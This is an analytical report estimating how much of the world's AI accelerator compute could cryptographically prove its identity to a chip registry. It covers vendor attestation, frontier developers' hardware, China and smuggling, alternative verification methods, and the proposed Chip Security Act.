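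Epoch also found that compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the total stock grew at that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 would have become about 42 million by September 2026, which matches the earlier estimate. New chips take about three months to install, so 42 million is also a reasonable guess at how many H100-equivalents are running in December 2026.

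This estimate divides the new chips among families by assuming that each company kept its share of sales from the last quarter of 2025. That puts Google's sales for the third quarter of 2026 at 1.9 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's estimate of 2 million (about 800,000 chips). The assumption probably overstates Google's second-quarter sales, but correcting that would change the strict figure by less than a percentage point.

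NVIDIA's sales in this period should be almost entirely Blackwell. The company had recently begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had not recognised any Rubin revenue by July. Rubin GPUs would count towards the strict figure anyway, since NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service offers attestation for them. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 250,000 Hopper-generation H200s were made for China, which is too few to matter here.

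| Measure | Chips, end of 2025 | Compute, end of 2025 | Compute, now | Range now, if GB200 and GB300 can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16% | 42% | 54% | 49–65% |
| Middle | 44% | 65% | 65% | 54–65% |
| Broad | 69% | 86% | 91% | 65–91% |

The strict figure has risen by 12 points because Blackwell has been replacing Hopper in NVIDIA's sales. The middle figure has barely changed because it includes both generations, and NVIDIA's share of new compute is about the same as its share of older compute.

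### The assumptions that matter most

Most Blackwell GPUs are in racks that pair them with NVIDIA's Grace processor. Epoch calls the 72-GPU version of these racks "overwhelmingly popular" but gives no percentage. If 80% of Blackwell compute were in GB200 and GB300 systems, and none of those systems could sign, the strict figure would be 11%, the middle one 22% and the broad one 47%.

The GB200 can probably produce a signed report (perhaps 90% likely), because NVIDIA's Corelib software supports Blackwell and runs on Arm processors such as Grace. But nobody appears to have published one. Someone with administrator access to one rack could generate a report and check it in an afternoon. This test would reduce the uncertainty in these figures more than any improvement in the sales data.

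If the Grace-based systems do sign, the strict figure depends most on Hopper. If an H100 can sign with CC mode off, the whole generation would count and the strict figure would rise to 65%. The lower end of the range, 49%, allows for chips that Epoch leaves out of its count, such as Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and those of start-ups like Cerebras. Epoch thinks these make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. The 49% assumes that they make up the full 10% and that none can sign.

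The main uncertainty in the middle figure is how many Hopper GPUs are in servers whose processors support confidential computing. There doesn't seem to be any public data on this. If half of the Hopper GPUs are in servers without that support, the figure falls to 60%, or to 54% if the omitted chips are also included.

The broad figure of 91% depends most on whether recent TPUs belong in it. Excluding them lowers it to 72%, and accounting for the omitted chips lowers it further, to 65%. Accepting any kind of host identity would instead add Trainium and raise the broad figure to about 96%.

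Errors in the sales estimates change the result much less. Using Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwells instead of Epoch's lower estimate would raise the strict figure for the end of 2025 from 42% to 45%. Epoch's old estimate for Trainium2 was almost twice what Amazon later disclosed, but using it would lower the strict figure by only about 1.5 percentage points.

The estimate also depends somewhat on the unit. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak arithmetic, and a chip with too little memory or slow links to other chips may achieve much less. Epoch now publishes a separate index for running models, which includes memory and communication between chips. Capacity grew 4.6 times in a year on a version of that index for AI agents, compared with 2.6 times for arithmetic. This suggests that newer chips make up a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its H100-equivalents.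 The strict figure would probably be higher on that measure, though newer TPUs would gain share as well as Blackwell.

### Retired, idle and smuggled chips

Epoch counts every chip sold since 2022 (or since 2024, for companies other than NVIDIA and Google) and doesn't subtract retired chips. Even if operators had retired every chip sold before 2024, the strict figure would only rise from 54% to 56%, and the middle one would stay at 65%. Those chips amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mostly A100s and early H100s.

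Idle chips are a larger problem, because sales have grown so quickly that a large share of all chips sold were sold recently. By the end of 2025, customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents but were running only 12 to 16 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The lower number is based on a delay of two quarters between sale and use. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and a few weeks by the end of that year. The delay from sale to use can be longer, because NVIDIA may book a sale before the cloud company has the hardware, for example when it sells to a server maker.

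The chips waiting for installation are disproportionately new Blackwells. If installation is delayed by two quarters, the strict figure for compute running today would be 51%. Chips also can't answer a challenge until they are powered on, so a registrar couldn't register them on delivery.

The sales data already include smuggled GPUs, because NVIDIA sold them before they were smuggled, so they don't change the total. But their owners are very unlikely to cooperate with a registrar. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Assuming these are all Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, counting them as unreachable would lower the middle figure for that date from 65% to 62%, or to 57% if smugglers had moved 1.6 million.

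Customs records provide some evidence of smuggling on this scale. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $35,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, the difference would pay for roughly 90,000 H100s. Some of those servers may not have contained AI chips, and there are many other routes into China.

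Other gaps in the sales data make coverage look higher than it is. Epoch leaves out gaming cards, few of which have a documented identity, so including the ones used for AI would lower coverage a little. It also rounds L40 sales down to zero, so some of the revenue it credits to the H100 came from the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU with no documented key. One analyst expected L40 sales of $2–3 billion in 2023, so this error is probably small next to the roughly $100 billion NVIDIA has earned from Hopper.

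### Coverage at the frontier developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute used by five of the companies that train the most capable models. At the end of 2025, these added up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, only about 38% of the world's AI compute then running.

A certificate registry could cover almost none or almost all of a developer's compute, depending on whose chips the developer uses. The percentages here are rough and assume GB200 and GB300 can sign.

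| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% interval) | Strict | Middle | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | About two thirds | Nearly all | New custom chip |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Close to zero | Close to zero | TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Well under 40% | At most about 40% | Trainium2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Perhaps 40–50% | Most | AMD GPUs, MTIA |
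| SpaceX's AI division | 0.6 (0.55–0.7) | Roughly half | Nearly all | Hopper GPUs |

OpenAI is the easiest of the large developers to cover, because it mostly trains and serves its models on NVIDIA GPUs. Its compute grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's additions had the same mix of chips as NVIDIA's sales, after a delay for installation. Blackwell made up about 80% of those sales outside China, so roughly 1.1 million of OpenAI's 1.7 million would be Blackwell.

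This could change, because Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. It is unclear whether that chip has a signed identity. The quantities are probably small so far, but in June Broadcom's chief executive described a commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). For comparison, OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

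Google DeepMind trains and serves its models on TPUs, so a registrar would depend on Google for practically all of that compute. Google also owns NVIDIA GPUs, but TPUs make up almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Many of the GPUs are probably for cloud customers, so they are weak evidence of how well a registry could cover Gemini.

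Anthropic has the most varied hardware. Two Amazon sites built for it, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips running at the end of 2025. That is nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or almost 60% of Anthropic's total. The rest was NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and more Trainium, so its strict coverage must have been well under 40%.

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents of NVIDIA GPUs. That should have raised the share of Anthropic's compute that a registry could cover. However, SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has also ordered at least a million TPUs. If they are all Ironwoods, they will provide 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. Some of these TPUs are for data centres outside Google's control, where Google's records would be more useful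 to a registrar.

NVIDIA supplies most of Meta's compute, and AMD supplies a substantial minority. Epoch AI attributes most purchases of AMD's Instinct GPUs to Meta and Microsoft, but cautions in its *Methodology* (2026) that this is based on 2024 estimates. Meta has also deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. It is unclear how Meta divides this compute between its frontier models and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

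SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, uses NVIDIA GPUs almost exclusively. According to an Epoch AI dataset, its Colossus 1 data center reached 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025, when few Blackwell GPUs had reached customers. Most of the GPUs there must therefore be Hoppers, which a registrar could check only in confidential computing (CC) mode, as far as NVIDIA's documentation shows. Anthropic now rents these GPUs, so the same limit applies to compute that Anthropic uses.

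As a group, the five developers are no better covered than everyone else. Google DeepMind's TPUs and the Trainium2 chips at Anthropic's two sites made up 37% of the group's total, or about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Even if every other chip were a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, the group's middle figure would be at most 63%, compared with 65% for the world.

These estimates date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

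### Coverage in China

Strict coverage of the chips that Chinese companies have legally bought is zero. By the end of 2025, those companies had acquired about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of the chips in the table, or between 5% and 6% of the world total. Huawei's Ascends made up 63% of that compute. The middle coverage figure is 30%, all of it from the H20 and H800. The broad figure is about 94%, but nearly all the increase comes from Ascends that only Huawei or their operators could check.

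By chip count, the middle figure for China is 52%, because Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add little compute. But the 250,000 H200s made for China would increase China's H100-equivalents in the middle figure by about 70% if they all arrived.

Epoch's study of customs records puts a larger share of the world's compute in China, about 10%, and 72% in the United States. It tracks where chips ended up rather than who bought them. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, since smuggled chips add about 3 percentage points to the share that Chinese companies own legally. The smuggled chips are mostly recent NVIDIA GPUs, so they are probably the best-certified in the country, but also the least likely to be enrolled in a registry.

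Chinese developers disclose less about their hardware than American ones, and American ones don't disclose much. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* cites Epoch data in which the training hardware is known for only 38% of notable closed models. Among the larger Chinese developers:

- ByteDance bought about 20,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips in 2024, according to independent reporting that Epoch cites. There is no documented identity for these.
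- Meituan, a delivery company, reports training a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses. If these are Ascends, they belong in the broad figure. If they are Cambricon's, they fall outside all three.
- DeepSeek has long relied on NVIDIA GPUs, but it is also adopting Huawei's hardware.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train new ones. If this continues, the H20s and H800s in the middle figure will matter less. Epoch's totals for China exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A registrar could probably check this rented compute more easily than anything in China, since much of it is likely to be NVIDIA hardware in countries that cooperate with the United States.

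Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that the site had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2.

SpaceX installed most of Colossus 2 in 2026, when NVIDIA was selling almost nothing but Blackwell, so an inspector with a copy of NVIDIA's root certificate could probably check most of it without interrupting the work there. At Horinger, which uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, the inspector would have no public root certificate to check against and no documented command for requesting a signature. The inspector would also have more chips to check for the same amount of compute, since matching 81,000 H100s takes about 32,000 Blackwells, 105,000 Ascend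 910Cs or 230,000 910Bs.

Horinger has about 0.2% of the world's AI compute, so leaving it out barely changes global coverage. The omission would matter a great deal under a US-China agreement, because each side would mainly want to verify the other's largest sites. Epoch expects another building there to open in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950. That chip's driver already has a function for requesting a certificate, so the newest part of the site may be the easiest to check.

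### Chips that could sign and chips that have enrolled

The 54% refers to chips that could pass a signature check if their operators forwarded the challenge to them. There appears to be no public registry that sends such challenges, so the share of the world's compute enrolled in one is zero. The nearest equivalents are private. Google has a database of its Titan chips, and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence checks the GPUs of customers who sign up, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published how many have.

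A registry's coverage would equal the figures above multiplied by the share of eligible compute whose owners took part. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Subtracting TPUs, Trainium and most of AMD's GPUs leaves them with about 63% of NVIDIA's compute. If they own a similar share of today's Blackwells and enrolled them all, the registry would cover about a third of the world's AI compute (0.63 × 54%).

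Most frontier developers wouldn't enroll chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a registrar who wanted to check the GPUs OpenAI uses would go to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The signatures would show that the chips exist, but the registrar would need the cloud companies' contracts or billing records to find out which chips OpenAI was using.

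## How could the uncovered chips be registered?

As far as public documents show, about 46% of today's AI compute is in chips that can't prove their identity to an outsider in ordinary use. The covered share would grow most if companies whose hardware already has keys made them usable. NVIDIA could add about 11 percentage points by getting its Hopper GPUs to sign with confidential-computing (CC) mode off, and Google could add about 19 by letting outsiders check its recent TPUs. For chips without a usable key, such as V100s and most gaming cards, a registrar would have to rely on records, inspections or measurements of the chip, all of which are easier to fool.

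The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips, but the version of the bill that a House committee approved would accept a periodic inventory in place of a signature.

### Software updates for keys that already exist

Every H100 has a key in its fuses, so NVIDIA may need only new software to get a signature with CC mode off. If the driver is blocking the request, a new driver would be enough. If the GPU's firmware is blocking it, NVIDIA would have to release new firmware, which takes more effort to install across a fleet. An update would probably work (perhaps an 80% chance). NVIDIA can't change the boot code built permanently into the chip, but the H100 produces its attestation key after that code has run and loaded firmware that NVIDIA can replace.

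NVIDIA reportedly told Representative Bill Foster "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the Chip Security Act's tracking measures with the company (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). It put nothing in writing, and the bill allows several kinds of tracking, so this is weak evidence about Hopper. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations of location checks on H100s, but this doesn't settle whether the GPUs were in CC mode.

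NVIDIA now has a business reason to release such an update. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US must use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service gets signatures only from Blackwell and newer GPUs, so a neocloud with only H200s could install it and still have no signed proof of which chips it owns.

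An update would be most useful soon, because Hopper GPUs will fall from about 11% of compute today to about 4% by the end of 2027 if sales keep growing at their recent rate. Operators would also have to install the update, and an owner who is hiding GPUs has no reason to. A registrar could set a date after which any Hopper GPU that doesn't sign counts as unregistered.

The A100 probably has a key too, but enabling it would add less than one percentage point. An update can't enable a key on a chip that has none. NVIDIA could have an L40S generate one in software, but the chip has no protected hardware to store it in, so the operator could copy the key to another machine.

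### Certificates issued by the owner or a registrar

A chip with a key doesn't have to rely on its manufacturer's certificate forever. The Open Compute Project's draft lets a later owner certify a key that the device already has, in roughly these steps:

1. The owner asks the device which key pairs it has and what each one depends on, such as the firmware.
2. The owner chooses a key and sends a 32-byte nonce.
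3. The device returns the public key in a signed message that includes the nonce. The signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer or from someone who certified the device earlier.
4. The owner checks the message, issues a certificate and stores it in one of the device's certificate slots.
5. A verifier who later wants that certificate asks for that slot.

The signature in step 3 fixes a weakness in SPDM. SPDM's existing command returns a certificate request signed only by the key that needs the certificate, which doesn't show which device sent the request.

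A device can hold certificates from several owners at once, so an American and a Chinese registrar could each certify the same chip under their own root. Both would need to rely on the manufacturer's certificates only on the day they certified the chip.

The draft also describes a partial safeguard against a manufacturer keeping copies of its chips' secrets. In Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, one key depends on both the factory secret and a random value that someone can burn into the chip after delivery. A manufacturer with only the factory secret couldn't reproduce that key. However, the registrar would have to make sure that the operator didn't keep a copy of the random value. Google also hasn't confirmed that any TPU contains Caliptra.

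The contributors work at AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, so chipmakers may well adopt the idea. For now, the sections on finding a device's keys and on confidential computing are blank, and revocation is out of scope.

A registrar could use a simpler version of this approach with chips such as Intel's Gaudi 2, which signs challenges but has a certificate from an unknown issuer. An inspector would disconnect the server from the network, challenge each accelerator and record its public key. Later challenges would show whether the same key was still in use, without relying on a manufacturer's root certificate. This fails if the operator can extract the key or the chip has no key.

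### Opening Google's and Amazon's checks

Google could make its recent TPUs checkable without changing the chips. It would have to publish a root certificate or the public keys of its Titan security chips and provide a way to send those chips a nonce. If it didn't want competitors to learn the size of its fleet, it could give access only to the registrar.

The signatures would only show how many machines had responded, and Google could certify keys that don't belong to any TPU server. The registrar would therefore also want records from Broadcom and the factories that make the chips.

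Amazon has less left to disclose, because outsiders can already verify the signatures of its Nitro system. It could add a signed list of the accelerators attached to each rented machine. Trainium chips, which make up about 5% of the world's compute, could then be registered, although the registrar would still have to trust Amazon.

AMD's MI350 series, Huawei's Ascends and the A100 together account for another 7% or so. AMD and Huawei may only need to publish a root certificate, revocation data and instructions for sending a challenge.

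### Certificates on network cards and switches

Many AI servers also contain network cards with NVIDIA certificates, such as the ConnectX-7 and the BlueField-3, which has its own processor. NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* describes a chain of seven certificates. NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory during production, and the card generates the last three each time it starts. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a similar chain of six. A registrar should record the fourth certificate, since the later ones depend on the firmware. Both cards also have spare slots for customers' own certificates, so part of the Open Compute Project's idea already exists in hardware.

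Each switch tray connecting the GPUs in a GB200 rack has several identities. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, separate security chips sign for the management controller, a programmable chip, the CPU's start-up firmware and the switch chips. If a command-line request for the signed results doesn't include a nonce, the management controller generates one, so a registrar should supply their own. The tray also has a TPM, whose signing key has a certificate chain up to NVIDIA's identity root, according to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026).

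None of these keys is in a GPU, so they have the same weakness as other host identities. If an operator registered a server of A100s using its ConnectX-7 card and then sold the A100s, the card would still pass the next check, even if the operator had moved it to an ordinary file server.

A switch tray is somewhat better evidence, because it has little use outside a rack of NVIDIA GPUs. But an operator could still deceive a registrar by keeping the tray running after removing the GPUs. If the GPUs in GB200 racks turn out not to sign, a registrar could use the trays to confirm that a rack was switched on, then send an inspector to count the GPUs.

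### Measuring the chip's timing

Alpay and Alpay tried to identify GPUs from small differences in their timing. A GPU contains dozens of processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are spread across the chip. Data takes slightly longer to reach an SM from a distant part of the memory system than from a nearby one. Their program has the SMs take turns reading from memory, so that they don't interfere with each other, and counts the clock cycles each read takes. It then condenses the timings into a short summary and hashes the summary together with the program's code and settings.

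Alpay and Alpay call the result a "topology certificate", though no authority signs it. Any customer who can run a program on the GPU can produce one without administrator access, and a verifier can check it without a GPU.

They tested a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, all rented. The timings were steady. While the RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours, an SM's timing typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average.

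The program could also tell three generations of data-centre GPU apart:

| GPU | How its SMs group | Extra delay for reading across groups |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | One group of 80 | None |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles |

A cloud provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would be easy to catch. A full scan takes about 2.5 seconds.

A registry needs to tell two B200s apart, but Alpay and Alpay didn't test this. Their identity test compared one RTX 5090 with one RTX PRO 6000, and a classifier assigned all 358 SMs to the correct card from the pattern of timings alone. The cards are different products, with 170 and 188 working SMs and different amounts of cache, so the classifier may have picked up differences between the models. For distinguishing two units of the same model, they cite two earlier papers that are mainly about side-channel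 attacks, in which one program spies on another. The published evidence therefore shows that the method can identify a model, but not whether it can identify a unit.

Someone could test whether measurements can tell individual H100s apart by renting 20 of them, measuring each one, and repeating the measurements a week later after a restart. The error rate would determine what the measurements could be used for. If one pair of H100s in 10,000 looked the same, the measurements would be good enough to check whether a particular H100 had been swapped, since a substitute would have a 0.01% chance of passing. But a registrar who found an unknown H100 and searched for it among 4.5 million registered Hopper GPUs would get about 450 false matches.

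An operator could also cheat by saving a GPU's timings, selling the GPU and submitting the old timings at the next check. The hashes show that nobody has altered the summary since the program produced it, but they don't show that it came from a real GPU that day. Alpay and Alpay argue that another GPU couldn't answer in place of the registered one because its timings would differ, but this holds only if the other machine doesn't have a copy of the registered GPU's timings. The method is therefore more convincing when the registrar rents the GPU and runs the program than when the operator sends in the results.

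Its main advantage is that it might work on A100s, V100s and gaming cards, which have no documented way to sign. It could also provide rough evidence of location. In a separate network test, Alpay and Alpay placed the V100 within 270 km of its declared site.

### Sales records, serial numbers and inspections

Sales records, unlike signatures, can reveal chips that an operator hasn't declared. If NVIDIA sold a company 10,000 A100s and the company registers 8,000, the registrar knows to ask about the other 2,000. Serial numbers show which 2,000 are missing, and can expose an operator who lists the same board at two sites. Sales records are less useful after a resale, and hardly useful at all for gaming cards that NVIDIA's partners sell through shops.

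Rental records can show who is using the chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now requires these lists before it allocates GPUs to neoclouds. Since November 19, 2026, overseas data centres have also needed a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If that is the usual measure in US export rules (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits), the threshold is about 760 H100s. These records depend on honest reporting, and a customer could rent through a shell company.

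Inspectors can check the records against the hardware without examining every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, a random sample of 59 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspector should also run a program on each sampled chip, because a dummy server can carry a genuine sticker. The timing test would be useful for this even if it identifies only the model, provided the inspector controls the computer that runs it.

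The operator shouldn't get much notice of an inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating hardware off-site first. The operator could also borrow chips from another site to fill the gaps, so it would help to inspect both sites on the same day.

Inspections are probably the only remedy that could work for every kind of accelerator, but they are labour-intensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA itself will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there.

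### Waiting for old chips to be replaced

New chips will raise coverage only if more of them can sign than of the chips already in service. If the installed compute is $S_t$ and coverage is $c_t$, coverage a year later is

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{(1-r)\,S_t\,c_t + A_t\,s}{(1-r)\,S_t + A_t}$$

where $r$ is the share of compute that operators retire during the year, $A_t$ is the compute they add, and $s$ is the share of the added compute that can sign. This assumes that they retire every kind of chip at the same rate.

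The projections below start from 42 million H100-equivalents and coverage of 54%. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, operators will add about 66 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 164 million in the second. The table compares this with a case in which sales stay at their recent level of about 9 million a quarter. NVIDIA's share of recent sales gives $s$ = 66%. The retirement rates are illustrative.

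| Sales | New compute that can sign | Retired each year | Coverage, end of 2027 | Coverage, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 2.5-fold a year | 66% | 10% | 62% | 64% |
| Flat | 66% | 10% | 60% | 62% |
| Flat | 66% | 30% | 61% | 63% |
| Growing 2.5-fold a year | 50% | 10% | 51% | 51% |
| Growing 2.5-fold a year | 88% | 10% | 76% | 84% |

Tripling the retirement rate raises coverage by only one percentage point, because most of the compute in service will soon be new anyway. Coverage depends more on which chips companies buy. If Google's and Amazon's chips took enough of the market to cut the share that can sign, $s$, to 50%, coverage would fall even as old GPUs were retired. If every new TPU could sign for outsiders, $s$ would be about 88% and coverage would reach 84% by the end of 2028, even if Google did nothing about its existing TPUs.

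Operators may sell the chips they retire. An A100 that leaves a large cloud company's data centre could end up with a buyer unknown to the registrar, so a registry should record either who bought each retired chip or proof that it was destroyed.

### The Chip Security Act and other mandates

The Chip Security Act would require tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. As of December 4, 2026, it was close to becoming law. Eight House members introduced the House version in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December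 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

The committee's version of the bill, which Rehman quotes, doesn't appear to require a signed device identity. Within a year of it becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would also count. The final text could differ, but Faisal also describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

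Commerce could comply with a list of serial numbers and an annual visit. It might still choose signatures, because the mechanism has to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip, and Commerce would have trouble calling stickers reliable after the Supermicro case. Locating chips by timing their replies would also require signatures.

Supporters argue that tracking would let the US export more chips safely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without tracking, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes customers towards Chinese chips, or approve them and accept more smuggling. Dorsey stresses that the US doesn't know where its most advanced chips go.

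The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, objected in March that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection is hard to accept for identity checks on Blackwell, which NVIDIA already offers as a daily service, but it is stronger for older chips and for verifying location. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

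Others object to the policy itself. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should pass the defence bill without chip measures, to avoid harming the US chip industry. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government also opposes the measures, calling them a threat to those supply chains.

Rehman thinks the bill is too weak because "periodic" inspections needn't be random and the deadlines are too long. The original version gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

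Even a strict version would leave most chips out of a registry, because it would apply only to exports and transfers abroad, and roughly 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Chips already installed abroad might also go unregistered until someone moved or resold them.

The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower programme, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The programme could expose undeclared chips of any kind, including those that can't sign.

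NVIDIA's new rule for neoclouds may have an effect before any of these laws do. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, well under 1% of the roughly 16 million data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA has sold since 2022. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. But according to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA hasn't announced when the rule takes effect, which GPUs it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.
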